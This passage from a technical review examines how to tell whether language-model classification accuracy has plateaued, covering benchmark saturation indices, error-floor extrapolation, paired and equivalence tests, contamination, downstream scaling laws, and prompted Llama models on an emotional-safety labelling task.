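If the five models tie, the index is 1. A gap of one standard error gives an index of 0.37, and a gap of two standard errors gives 0.02. The researchers call an index of at least 0.7 high and one of at least 0.9 very high.

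Suppose the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 93% on a test of 100 items. The standard errors of the two scores are 2.2 and 2.5 points, and the standard error of the gap between them is 3.4 points. R is the gap divided by its standard error, or about 0.60. This gives an index of 0.70, which just counts as high.

This formula has n^0.5 where the usual formula for the standard error has n, so a test of 10,000 items is counted as if it had 100. With n, the standard error of the gap in the example is 0.34 points, R is about 6, and the index is practically zero. By ordinary statistical standards, a two-point gap on 10,000 items is very strong evidence that the models differ.

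Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of n, the number of test items, because their tests range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and using n itself would almost automatically give the largest tests low index values. That is a reasonable worry, since even a trivial gap is statistically significant on a huge test. But they define saturation as the point where top models cannot be reliably told apart, and with n^0.5 the index can be high even when the top models clearly differ.

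### Results on 60 benchmarks

The researchers calculated the index for 60 text benchmarks from public leaderboards. It was at least 0.7 for 29 of them and at least 0.9 for 14. Most of the 60 test mathematics, programming or question answering, so these counts are weak evidence of how common saturation is among classification tasks in the strict sense.

In a regression that included all the recorded benchmark properties, age and test size were the most consistent predictors. Older benchmarks had higher values and larger tests had lower ones. Age on its own has a modest effect. The share of saturated benchmarks rises from 42.9% among those less than two years old to 54.5% among those more than five years old, but this difference is not statistically significant. Age is also associated with quality. The 40 benchmarks with documented problems, such as wrong labels or test items that had leaked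 into training data, were on average 51.5 months old, compared with 30.9 months for the other 20.

Larger tests do separate models better, but part of the effect of test size in a regression on this index comes from the formula. If two benchmarks have the same top scores but one has 16 times as many items, the larger benchmark has twice the R and a lower index, regardless of what the models can do.

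Akhtar and colleagues also report that private test sets saturate as much as public ones, and they advise against relying on secrecy. But only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to show whether hiding the test items helps. If two of those four were saturated, the true rate among private tests could be anywhere from 7% to 93%.

### How much the index depends on its settings

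Changing the settings reorders the benchmarks only a little but moves most of them to another category. When the researchers used n instead of n^0.5, the ranking stayed close to the original (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks kept their category. When they used the top three models instead of the top five, 48.3% kept theirs. The table shows the index recalculated with n for the five benchmarks whose details they give.

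| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth | Index with n^0.5 | Index with n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (mixed, regularly updated) | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Math-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | near zero |
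| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | near zero |

The order is the same in both columns, so the index is a fair way to rank benchmarks by how close their top models' scores are. But claims such as "29 of 60 are saturated" depend heavily on the exponent. The settings also fit poorly with the researchers' own test, which counts models as statistically alike when the gap is below 1.96 standard errors. By that test, the top models are alike on every benchmark with an index above 0.02, including Humanity's Last Exam at 0.22, which the researchers describe as clearly able to separate models.

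### Saturation and stagnation

A benchmark is saturated, rather than stagnant, when the top scores are near its ceiling. But the index from Akhtar and colleagues uses the best observed score in place of the ceiling, so the best model is always at the ceiling. The index therefore measures only whether the top models are alike, and it is as high for stagnation as for saturation. Math-500's top models score 98 to 99%, so there is little left to gain. LiveBench has an even higher index with scores around 79%, and the researchers describe it as stagnant.

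WiC, one of the SuperGLUE tasks, is a good example from classification. Systems must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. On the leaderboard that Declerck and colleagues examined, the five best systems overall scored between 77.1% and 77.7% on WiC's 1,400 test items, a spread of about eight items. The index for these scores is 0.996 with n^0.5 and 0.87 with n, so the bunching does not depend on the exponent. The systems came from different organisations and differed greatly in size, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether 77% is a limit of the task.

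The same problem arises in question answering. Majumdar used the index to compare kinds of task and found that the top models' scores cluster well below perfect on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and QuAC, a set of conversational questions. He takes this as a sign that the tasks are ambiguous. Bowman and Dahl mention that 36% of the short-answer annotations in Natural Questions differ significantly from the majority answer. This supports his interpretation for that dataset with evidence from the labels, which is needed to show that a ceiling exists.

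A leaderboard index also compares models at one moment without including their size, so it cannot show whether making a model larger still helps. To test that, a study needs scores from models of different sizes.

### Extrapolating a floor from a size curve

Suppose three models, each larger than the last by the same factor, have errors of 16%, 14% and 13%. The second gain, 1 point, is half the first. If the gains keep halving, the remaining ones (0.5, 0.25 and so on) add up to 1 point, and the error approaches a floor of 12%. This is the power law with a floor from the discussion of pre-training loss. If the models are a factor of ten apart in size, halving the error above the floor at each step corresponds to an exponent of about 0.30.

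With errors e₁, e₂ and e₃, the floor is e₃ − (e₂ − e₃)² / ((e₁ − e₂) − (e₂ − e₃)). The denominator is the difference between two small gains, so a slight change in any of the errors can change the floor a lot. The table keeps the first two errors at 16% and 14% and varies the third.

| Third error | Gains | Estimated floor |
|---|---|---|
| 12.0% | 2.0, 2.0 | none, the gains are not shrinking |
| 12.6% | 2.0, 1.4 | 9.3% |
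| 13.0% | 2.0, 1.0 | 12.0% |
| 13.4% | 2.0, 0.6 | 13.1% |
| 14.0% | 2.0, 0.0 | 14.0%, already reached |

On a test of 1,000 items, an error rate of 13% has a standard error of about 1.1 points. Every row of the table is within one standard error of the middle row, so the data are compatible with both a model that has stopped improving and one whose error is still falling with no sign of a floor.

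Using the same items for all three models helps somewhat, because luck in the choice of items affects them all. If exactly one of the two larger models is right on 5% of the items, the standard error of the gain between them is about 0.7 points. Shifting the gain by that much in either direction still gives a floor anywhere from 2.7% to 13.6%. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 points would take about 50,000 items.

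The estimated floor also assumes that the gains keep shrinking by the same ratio. Gains of 2, 1, 2/3 and 1/2 would fit the three errors equally well, but would take the error below 12% at the fifth model. Three points determine a curve with three unknowns exactly, so no data remain to test it. A power law without a floor would cut the error by an eighth at each step, from 16% to 14% to 12.25%. The only evidence for a floor in this example is therefore the 0.75-point gap between 12.25% and the third model's 13%, which is less than one standard error on 1,000 items.

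*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) makes the same point about loss. Uncertainty about the exponent matters more the further the curve extends beyond the data, and having to estimate the floor adds to the uncertainty. The paper recommends holding back the results for some sizes, repeating the runs with different random seeds, and checking whether the fitted curve predicts the held-back results.

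### One model family, several sizes, several seeds

Leaderboards mix models that differ in training data, design and fine-tuning as well as in size. To attribute a plateau to size, a study should compare models from one family that differ in little else. *Pixel is All You Need* (2026) is a good example, although it studies step-by-step image generation, not classification. It trained five models with different seeds at each size from 7.6 million to 130 million parameters and fitted a power law to the median errors. It then tested the power law's prediction on a 458-million-parameter model left out of the fit. In relative terms, the measured error was 2% lower than predicted on text tasks and 8% higher on a visual task.

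That test can also detect a plateau. If a floor were starting to matter, larger models would land above a line fitted without one, and the gap would grow with size. A single result 8% above the line could be noise or the start of a plateau, and only testing a still larger model would show which.

The smaller models need careful tuning too. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 to 268 million parameters and varied how many hyperparameter settings (choices such as the learning rate) they tried at each size. With 4 settings per size, they could see no scaling law. With 16, the results were still too noisy to estimate one. The law was visible but imprecise with 64 settings, and accurate with 256. Small models were much harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

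They measured pre-training loss, but the same problem could distort a classification curve. If poor tuning raised the smallest model's error in the example above from 16% to 17%, the gains would be 3 points and 1 point, and the estimated floor would rise from 12% to 12.5%. Tuning small models poorly therefore makes a plateau look closer than it is. Scores on downstream tasks can also follow irregular curves even when every model is well tuned.

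Two runs of the same training recipe with different random seeds give different models. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared two ways of compressing a model to save memory, both tuned on a small sample of text. Using a different sample reversed which method scored higher in five of eight comparisons. A larger test set does not remove this variation, so a study should train several models at each size and report the spread of their scores.

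### Paired comparison on the same items

McNemar's test compares two models using only the items that one gets right and the other gets wrong, because the remaining items don't show which model is better. *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026) applied it to classifiers that choose a medical specialty from patients' descriptions of their symptoms, using 546 test items. An SVM, an older kind of classifier without pre-training, was right on 51 items that a recurrent neural network got wrong, while the network was right on 22 that the SVM got wrong. A split this uneven would be unlikely if the two models were equally accurate (p = 0.001).

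Google's Gemini beat xAI's Grok on 17 items and lost on 6, which gives p = 0.035. But the study compared four pairs of models, and the more comparisons a study makes, the more likely one of them is to look significant by chance. Correcting for this raised p to 0.104. A study that compares many model sizes needs the same correction.

Two models with the same accuracy can still differ on many items. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original from published results. The share of items that only one of the two models got right was typically about five times the difference in accuracy. In 145 comparisons the accuracies were identical, and in 128 of those the models got different items right. Equal scores at two model sizes can therefore hide real gains on some items and losses on others. The flat average is misleading if the larger model gains on the clear items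 and loses on the ones with doubtful labels.

### Testing for equivalence

A non-significant difference does not show that two models are equally good. In the Bangla study, the SVM and XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder, differed by 1.28 points (seven items), which was not significant. The researchers conclude that the SVM is a defensible and much cheaper alternative. That may be true, but 546 items are too few to show it. If the two models disagreed on 13% of items, as the SVM and the recurrent network did, the true gap could easily be close to 4 points.

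To show that a difference is small, Singh argues, researchers should state in advance the largest difference they would count as negligible, called the margin. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the new model is better by at least the margin and the other to rule out that it is worse by at least the margin. Of 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original, Singh found none that had stated a margin. The number of items needed is roughly

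n = (2.49 × √d / m)²

where d is the share of items on which exactly one model is right and m is the margin. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, d is typically 14%, and a margin of 2 points requires 2,164 items. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of items would raise this to 7,727. Halving the margin quadruples the requirement.

Singh intends these numbers to give an 80% chance of success when the models are truly equal, but each of the two tests has that chance separately. The chance of passing both is about 60%, and raising it to 80% takes about 3,000 items on MMLU. A claim of a plateau needs only one of the tests, because it only has to rule out that the larger model is better by the margin or more, so the formula is correct for this purpose.

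In the example with errors of 16%, 14% and 13%, the last gain was 1 point. Showing that the next step brings less than half a point would take about 12,400 items if the models disagree on 5% of them. With 1,000 items, the test could only rule out gains of about 1.8 points or more, which is larger than the previous gain. The 3,080 test messages in BANKING77 could rule out a gain of about 1 point. Few classification datasets are large enough to confirm a plateau as precisely as people usually claim one.

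The margin has to suit the question. *NOLLI* (2026) used a margin of 10 points to test whether models do equally well on Korean and English versions of the same kinds of puzzle. All 12 models that scored above the floor passed, although a paired test on part of the data found real differences of up to 4.8 points for four of them. A 10-point margin may be acceptable for that purpose, but it is larger than most of the gains from scaling in this field.

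The same relative reduction in error is harder to detect when scores are already high. Bowman and Dahl note that going from 98% to 98.1% cuts errors by the same proportion as going from 80% to 81%, and they say that detecting it takes about a hundred times as much test data. The standard formula gives about twelve times as much, because scores close to 100% also vary less. Detecting a gain from 80% to 81% already takes a few thousand items, so detecting one from 98% to 98.1% still takes tens of thousands.

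### Contamination and format errors

A model trained on the test items can score well without being able to do the task. Declerck and colleagues describe a question-answering model whose accuracy on one dataset fell from 76% to below 2% when neither the question nor the answer had appeared in its training data. Akhtar and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark samples.

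Contamination can distort a curve of scores against model size in either direction. If every model has memorised the test, scores bunch near 100% and look like mastery. If larger models have memorised more of it, the curve keeps rising even after the underlying ability stops improving. The most direct check is to write new items by the same procedure after the models' training data ends. The new items must be as hard as the old ones, or the comparison only shows a change in difficulty.

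Scoring can create a plateau too. On a set of school mathematics problems, Singh found that changing only the rule that extracts the final answer from the same model output raised accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6%. This was one model on one task, but the effect is far larger than the gains that plateau studies look for. Similarly, a classification model may get no credit for writing "refund request" when the label is "request refund". A study should count the answers that match no label at each model size and check by hand what they meant. If small models often break the format and large ones never do, part of the apparent gain from scale is only better formatting.

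Faulty answer keys can lower scores in the same way for models of every size. Akhtar and colleagues cite SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, where OpenAI reported that the automatic checks reject correct solutions to many tasks that models often fail.

### A separate estimate of the ceiling

Even a well-measured plateau could be a limit of the model family, so a study also needs an estimate of the ceiling that doesn't come from the models' scores, such as one from repeated human labels.

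The human score of 80% on WiC is a misleading ceiling for the systems, which reached 77%. WiC's labels come from dictionaries and similar resources that divide words into senses. The people who took the test were not lexicographers and did not see those divisions, so their score measures how well ordinary readers guess a dictionary's distinctions. One item pairs a senator who received severe criticism from an opponent with a politician who received public criticism for his stance, and "criticism" is labeled as having a different meaning in each. A model that learned the dictionaries' conventions could score higher than people, but if many labels are as doubtful as this one, the extra points would have little to do with understanding words.

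## Does better pre-training carry over to classification?

Developers judge a language model during training by its pre-training loss, an upstream measure. A bank that uses the model to sort customer messages cares about its accuracy on that downstream task. If loss reliably predicted accuracy, a developer could train a few small models and use them to predict a much larger model's accuracy, including any plateau, before paying to train it. Researchers call formulas for this kind of prediction downstream scaling laws.

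### From loss to accuracy

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, proposed a formula whose general form is

y = a·exp(c·x) + b

Here y is the score on the task and x is the model's loss on validation text, which developers keep out of training. The constants a, b and c come from fitting the curve to small models. For accuracy, c is negative, so the score is close to b when the loss is very high and rises as the loss falls. The score follows a straight line when plotted against exp(c·x), which makes it easy to extend to larger models.

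Suppose a yes-or-no task has b = 0.5 (the accuracy of guessing), a = 2 and c = −1. The losses in the table come from the refitted Chinchilla law.

| Parameters | Pre-training loss | Predicted accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.53 | 65.9% | |
| 10 billion | 2.13 | 73.8% | 7.9 points |
| 100 billion | 1.96 | 78.2% | 4.4 points |
| 1 trillion | 1.88 | 80.5% | 2.3 points |
| No limit | 1.82 | 82.5% | 2.0 points |

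Each tenfold increase in parameters adds about half as much accuracy as the last because the loss falls more and more slowly towards its floor. The formula itself doesn't flatten, since a given drop in loss adds more accuracy at a low loss than at a high one. The floor reflects how predictable ordinary text is, so the 82.5% limit doesn't depend on how ambiguous the task's labels are. A law of this kind can therefore predict a plateau well below the task's ceiling.

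Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three text collections. They fitted the formula to six models' average error on 17 tasks, then used it to predict the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model that took about 20 times as much computation. The predictions were off by 0.05%, 0.14% and 2.94% of the true error for the three collections.

Predictions for single tasks were much worse. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible ending for a short description, they were off by 26% to 82% of the true error. If the true error were 30%, a miss of 82% would mean a prediction of about 5% or 55%. The accurate prediction for the average also depended on the largest of the six models. Leaving that model out of the fit raised the miss from 0.05% to 10.6%. The poor single-task predictions are the relevant ones for someone choosing a classifier,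 who has one task rather than 17.

### Six shapes of curve

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to the same models and plotted all 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested them. Only 18 tasks (39%) followed the formula closely enough to count as predictable. They sorted the other 28 into five groups:

- Inverse: the score falls as the loss improves.
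- Non-monotonic: the score changes direction, for example by rising and then falling.
- Noisy: the score improves overall, but with a lot of scatter.
- Trendless: the score shows no clear relation to the loss.
- Breakthrough: the score stays low for small models and then climbs steeply, in an S-shape.

Inverse scaling, where larger models score worse, can occur when patterns learned in pre-training lead to wrong answers on a task. A larger model is better at predicting how people usually write, so it may finish a famous saying from memory when the instructions ask for a different ending. On some tasks the score recovers at still larger sizes, which researchers call U-shaped scaling. A study that tests only sizes below the recovery would show that scaling hurts.

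Several of these shapes can look like a plateau. If the small models in a study all score near chance on a breakthrough task, their flat scores don't show that larger models will improve. Scores can also seem to have levelled off if the study stops near the peak of a non-monotonic curve, just before they fall.

The 39% depends on the models tested. Gadre and colleagues chose their 17 tasks because at least one model with 154 million parameters beat chance on them by ten points or more. No model of that size did so on the other 29, which makes the lack of a clean curve there less surprising. The largest model had 6.9 billion parameters, and the share of predictable tasks could be different among larger models. The tasks are also mostly question answering and reasoning puzzles rather than assigning texts to a fixed list of labels.

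### How the set-up changes the curve

Models trained on different texts can only be compared if their losses are measured on the same validation text, and Lourie, Hu and Cho showed that the choice of that text can reverse the result. They compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a more mixed collection. On HellaSwag, both groups followed the same curve of score against loss when the validation text was C4, but the C4 models appeared much better at the same loss when it was computer code. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, the RedPajama models looked better when the validation text was C4 and worse when it was code.

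This is probably because C4 contains little code. A model trained on it has a high loss on code, which moves its point along the horizontal axis without changing its task score. Both plots show the same models, so whether one "does better for its loss" depends partly on which loss the researcher chose.

A flat curve over a narrow range of losses is weak evidence that scores on a task have stopped improving. Scores on BoolQ, the yes-or-no question set from SuperGLUE, showed no trend across 200 checkpoints (saved versions of models) from a separate project, which had 20 million to 1 billion parameters, because the range of their losses was too narrow. Gadre and colleagues' models covered a wider range, and their BoolQ scores clearly rose as the loss fell.

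The reverse happened with CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, whose curve was non-monotonic for Gadre and colleagues' models and clean for the other project's. The two projects used different prompts and model designs, and Gadre and colleagues' version of the test had fewer answer choices. Lourie, Hu and Cho left out another task because the evaluation software had contained wrong answers for it.

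### Do other metrics scale more smoothly?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a prompt. To calculate accuracy on a multiple-choice task, researchers keep only the probabilities of the listed choices, rescale them to add up to one, and count the most probable choice as the model's answer. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed these steps on 12 benchmarks with five families of models and measured, for each question, how closely the score tracked the computation used in training.

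On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the unscaled probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with computation for about 90% of the questions. After the researchers rescaled the probabilities to the listed choices, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. Converting the probabilities into right and wrong answers weakened the correlation further.

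Whether a model picks the right label also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong ones. If it gives the right label a probability of 0.4 on a question with four labels, it is right when the others get 0.2 each and wrong when one of them gets 0.6. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of the right and wrong choices tend to rise together as computation grows. So if a prompted classifier compares label probabilities, a larger model could give higher probabilities to both "failed top-up" and "reverted top-up" without getting better at telling them apart.

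A smoother metric helps only partly. The Brier score, the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the right answer, did not restore the relation because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong choices. The probability of the right answer alone does scale smoothly, but *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that this measure needs a closed set of answers and may not track the performance people want. Classification always has a closed set of answers, so only the second concern applies.

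Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the loss and predict accuracy directly from computation. For models trained with a fixed number of tokens per parameter, they propose

−log Q = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy, C is the computation spent on training, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tasks, they first rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. The formula gives an S-shaped curve. If −log Q halves at each step, from 2 to 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, accuracy goes from 14% to 37%, 61%, 78% and 88%. The gains are largest in the middle.

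They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters in 130 experiments and fitted the formula to the smaller runs. Its predictions for the larger runs were off by an average of 2.0 points across 12 benchmarks, with errors ranging from 0.5 points on science questions to 5.6 on school mathematics. This is good evidence against the claim that downstream scores are unpredictable, but it covers only a small increase in scale. The largest predicted run used 6.7 times as much computation as the largest fitted one, which corresponds to a model only about 2.6 times as large if the number of tokens per parameter is fixed.

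The formula also cannot be used to detect a ceiling, because Krajewski and colleagues assume that accuracy approaches 100% as computation grows. They acknowledge that ambiguous or mislabelled items can make this impossible, and offer a version with a lower ceiling. An average error of two points is also larger than many of the gains a plateau study has to detect.

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) used a small neural network instead of a single formula. They trained it to predict the rest of a model's accuracy curve from the first 20% of the model's training run and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the predictions were off by an average of 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for an S-shaped formula fitted to each task, even though only the formula received the true later losses.

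Hu and colleagues argue that averaging the loss over all tokens discards useful information, since two models with the same average can be good at predicting different things. Their results support this. On eight of the ten tasks they report separately, a network that saw no losses beat one that saw only average losses. Every method had trouble predicting BoolQ. The network missed by 5.3 points there, not much better than the 7.0 points from always guessing the task's average accuracy, but by only 0.5 points on HellaSwag.

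### Models with the same loss

Downstream scores also track pre-training loss more consistently when the pre-training data is held fixed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) covers 28 models trained from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 to 500 billion training tokens. On 12 downstream tasks, models with the same loss scored about the same, regardless of their size or amount of training. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar result for models trained with different ways of stretching a limited supply of text. Their average accuracy over five tasks fell on a single curve against loss, though an average can hide differences on individual tasks.

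Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested which choices matter, using over 6,000 checkpoints. Instead of accuracy they measured the task loss, which is low when the model gives the right answer a high probability. It followed a power law with a floor:

task loss = K × (text loss − text floor)^κ + task floor

K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the model's size, training settings or basic design hardly moved the curve, while changing the pre-training data moved it a lot. Two models with 417 million parameters and the same design both had an average loss of 3.58 on five validation texts, but the one trained on educational web pages had an average task loss of 4.04, and the one trained on C4 had 4.78.

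In this study, the loss followed a regular pattern, but accuracy did not. One of the models never beat guessing on ARC-Challenge, even though its task loss followed the curve. A developer could therefore see the loss improve steadily while the accuracy of a classifier built on the model stayed flat.

These findings are compatible with the 39%, because models with equal losses can have equal scores even if nobody can predict the scores at a lower loss. Lourie and colleagues make this distinction in their 2026 study of tuning small models. They found that two model designs trained on the same data followed a common trend on several tasks. They use loss to choose between designs, but warn that loss no longer tracks scores in the same way when the data change. A larger model trained on the same text should therefore improve classification only as far as it lowers the loss, but a change of pre-training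 data can help even without lowering the loss.

### Saturation in image classification

The classic test of whether downstream accuracy levels off while pre-training improves used image models. *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training* (Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues, 2021) collected more than 4,800 experiments by researchers who had trained the models for other purposes. The models, mostly Vision Transformers, came in three designs and had 10 million to 10 billion parameters. They were pre-trained to classify images, most of them on JFT, a Google collection of 303 million images in 18,000 classes, and others on ImageNet21K, which has 14 million images in 21,000 classes.

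To measure downstream accuracy, the researchers froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its outputs, using between 1 and 25 labelled images per class. The tasks included recognising car models, land use in aerial photographs and types of tissue under a microscope. On most of them, downstream accuracy levelled off as upstream accuracy rose, often far below 100%. The same levelling off appeared when they plotted log-odds or the logarithm of the error, so the 100% limit on accuracy does not fully explain it.

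They described the relation with a power law and a floor:

e_DS = k × (e_US)^α + e_IR

Here e_DS is the downstream error, e_US is the upstream error, k and α are fitted constants, and e_IR is the downstream error that would remain if the upstream error were zero. The table shows the formula with k = 0.5, α = 0.8 and e_IR = 0.1.

| Upstream error | Downstream error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 34.0% | |
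| 20% | 23.8% | 10.2 points |
| 10% | 17.9% | 5.9 points |
| 5% | 14.6% | 3.4 points |
| 0% | 10.0% | 4.6 points |

A model with no upstream error would still misclassify 10% of the downstream items. Each halving of the upstream error removes about 43% of the downstream error above this floor. A downstream error of 11% would require an upstream error of about 0.75%.

Abnar and colleagues fitted the formula to the upper edge of the cloud of points, which shows the best downstream accuracy for each level of upstream accuracy. A fit to all the models would describe the average model, and that average depends on which models researchers happened to train. Points on the straight line between two models also count as achievable, because picking one of the two at random for each image gives an accuracy between theirs on both tasks. When the researchers held back the models with the highest upstream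 accuracy and predicted their results, the error from the fit to the edge was about a tenth of the error from the fit to all points.

A controlled experiment varied model size, the amount of upstream data and training length separately. All three moved the models along the same curve relating upstream and downstream scores, so scaling affected the downstream score almost entirely through the upstream score. This matches the later results on text, where models with the same data and loss had similar scores.

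### Why the floor is not the Bayes error

Abnar and colleagues call e_IR the irreducible error, but at least part of it must come from the pre-trained model and the shortage of labelled examples. It changed substantially when they replaced JFT with ImageNet21K as the upstream data, and it usually fell when the classifier had more labelled examples per class. The Bayes error can't explain these changes, because it depends only on the downstream task's inputs and labels, which stayed the same throughout. It could still account for the rest of e_IR. If the fits are accurate, the Bayes error can be no higher than the lowest e_IR reached by any combination of upstream data and number of examples.

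The difference between tasks may depend on which of the network's layers suit each task. The lower layers, which process the image first, pick up general features that many tasks share, and the upper layers pick up finer ones that suit the upstream classes. The researchers trained the linear classifier on the output of each layer in turn. For ImageNet, whose photographs resemble the upstream data, higher layers gave better accuracy. For land use and microscope images, where accuracy levelled off early, the last layer was not the best. On the microscope images, the fifth or sixth layer did better.

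Abnar and colleagues conclude that accuracy on a task saturates early when the network lacks the fine-grained features the task needs. Further upstream training makes the network better at telling everyday photographs apart, which doesn't help much with tissue samples. The evidence is a correlation, though a close one. For each task, the curve of accuracy against layer had almost the same shape as the curve of accuracy against upstream performance.

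Upstream and downstream accuracy can move in opposite directions. Weight decay is a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. When the researchers increased it for the final layer alone, upstream accuracy eventually fell, but accuracy on some downstream tasks kept rising. The linear classifier replaces the final layer, so the downstream task can't use anything the network stores there. A stronger penalty pushes that information into the layers below. The best setting differed between tasks, so no single version of the model was best for all of them.

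### How far the image result applies to text

The image study differs from most uses of language models in three ways. Its models were pre-trained on labeled images, whereas language models learn by predicting the next token. Its classifiers used frozen features, but people usually prompt or fine-tune a language model. The tasks that saturated earliest were also very different from the upstream images, while a large text collection may well contain bank complaints and film reviews.

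Accuracy still levelled off when Abnar and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights on 19 image tasks, so saturation did not depend on freezing the network. Each task had only 1,000 examples, however, and they suggest that the benefit of pre-training fades as labelled data grow. They left language tasks to future work.

Among the later studies of text, Mayilvahanan and colleagues come closest to a replication. Using a formula of the same shape, they confirm that the task floor depends on the pre-training data. But they measured the probability of given answers rather than the accuracy of a trained classifier, so they don't show that text classification saturates. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) also separates progress in pre-training from progress on downstream tasks, in models that learn from written descriptions of molecules. Pre-training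 loss fell steadily with more data and larger models, but in some settings it did not predict the downstream results.

An older text experiment did use trained classifiers, both on frozen features and with fine-tuning. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, pre-trained models with 2 million to 730 million parameters on artificial text, for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss. Some of this text came from an existing language model limited to its 2,000 most frequent tokens. Among models that reached the minimum loss, larger ones still did better on QNLI, a GLUE task that involves judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Accuracy also kept improving with longer training after the loss stopped falling.

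Here the downstream score kept improving after the upstream score levelled off, the reverse of the image result. This is also an exception to the rule that models with equal losses score alike. Liu and colleagues attribute it to the training algorithm. Many settings of the weights give the same loss, and training tends to find "flat" ones, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. Among their models with equal losses, flatter ones did better downstream. The effect may be smaller for models trained on real text, which are still some way above the lowest loss they could reach.

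The image study also suggests a test for text. If a classifier's accuracy levels off as models in one family get larger, researchers can keep the test set fixed and try models pre-trained on different data, or give the classifier more labelled examples. If accuracy then rises above the plateau, the plateau was not the task's ceiling. On BANKING77, for instance, frozen encoders pre-trained on conversations beat the larger, general-purpose BERT-Large, so a plateau near BERT-Large's score would not have been the ceiling.

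## Do larger models classify better when they are only prompted?

Most people who classify texts with a language model don't train it. They prompt a released model, and can pay for a larger one if a small one does badly. The gain from using a larger model varies a lot from task to task, and it is hard to measure because released models of different sizes usually differ in other ways too.

### Four sizes of Llama on emotional safety

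Pinzuti, Tüscher and Ferreira Castro (2025), in *Scaling behavior of large language models in emotional safety classification*, tested Meta's open Llama models at 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The models labeled short texts about mental health as safe, unsafe or borderline, first with no examples in the prompt (zero-shot) and then with three examples per label (few-shot). The three labels were equally common, so guessing would score about 33%.

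| Parameters | Zero-shot accuracy | Few-shot accuracy | Share of errors the examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 49.5% | 80.3% | 61% |
| 3 billion | 50.9% | 78.0% | 55% |
| 8 billion | 48.7% | 80.6% | 62% |
| 70 billion | 66.1% | 87.4% | 63% |

The three smaller models, which have up to 8 billion parameters, all score about 50% without examples and 80% with them. The 70-billion-parameter model scores higher in both cases, so a study that stopped at 8 billion would have found a plateau that does not hold at larger sizes.

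Nine examples improved classification more than a seventyfold increase in model size did. The smallest model with the examples beat the largest model without them by 14 points. The examples probably showed the models what the researchers meant by "borderline", which is hard to guess from the word alone.

In Pinzuti and colleagues' results, few-shot prompting narrowed the gap between small and large models in points of accuracy but not in relative error. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters added 17.4 points of accuracy without examples and 6.8 with them, but it cut errors by 34% without examples and 35% with them. Their conclusion that few-shot prompting substantially closed the gap therefore depends mostly on measuring the gap in points of accuracy.

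In a second task, the models sorted unsafe texts by type of harm. The table covers the three types with enough data for five runs of 100 texts each. The last two models had been trained on labelled texts from the same dataset. DistilBERT is a small encoder.

| Model | Controlled substances | Suicide and self-harm | Violence and hate | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, few-shot | 0% | 100% | 0% | 33.3% |
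| 3 billion, few-shot | 11.5% | 92.4% | 90.3% | 64.7% |
| 8 billion, few-shot | 68.9% | 94.6% | 63.5% | 75.7% |
| 70 billion, few-shot | 70.5% | 95.5% | 85.7% | 83.9% |
| 1 billion, fine-tuned | 78% | 81% | 99% | 86% |
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 77% | 79.3% | 95.5% | 83.9% |

Here the mean rises with each increase in model size, although the 8-billion-parameter model does much worse than the 3-billion one on violence and hate. Fine-tuning lifts the smallest model to the level of the 70-billion one. The fine-tuned model's two-point lead is too small to mean much on 300 texts per run.

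### Problems with the emotional safety data

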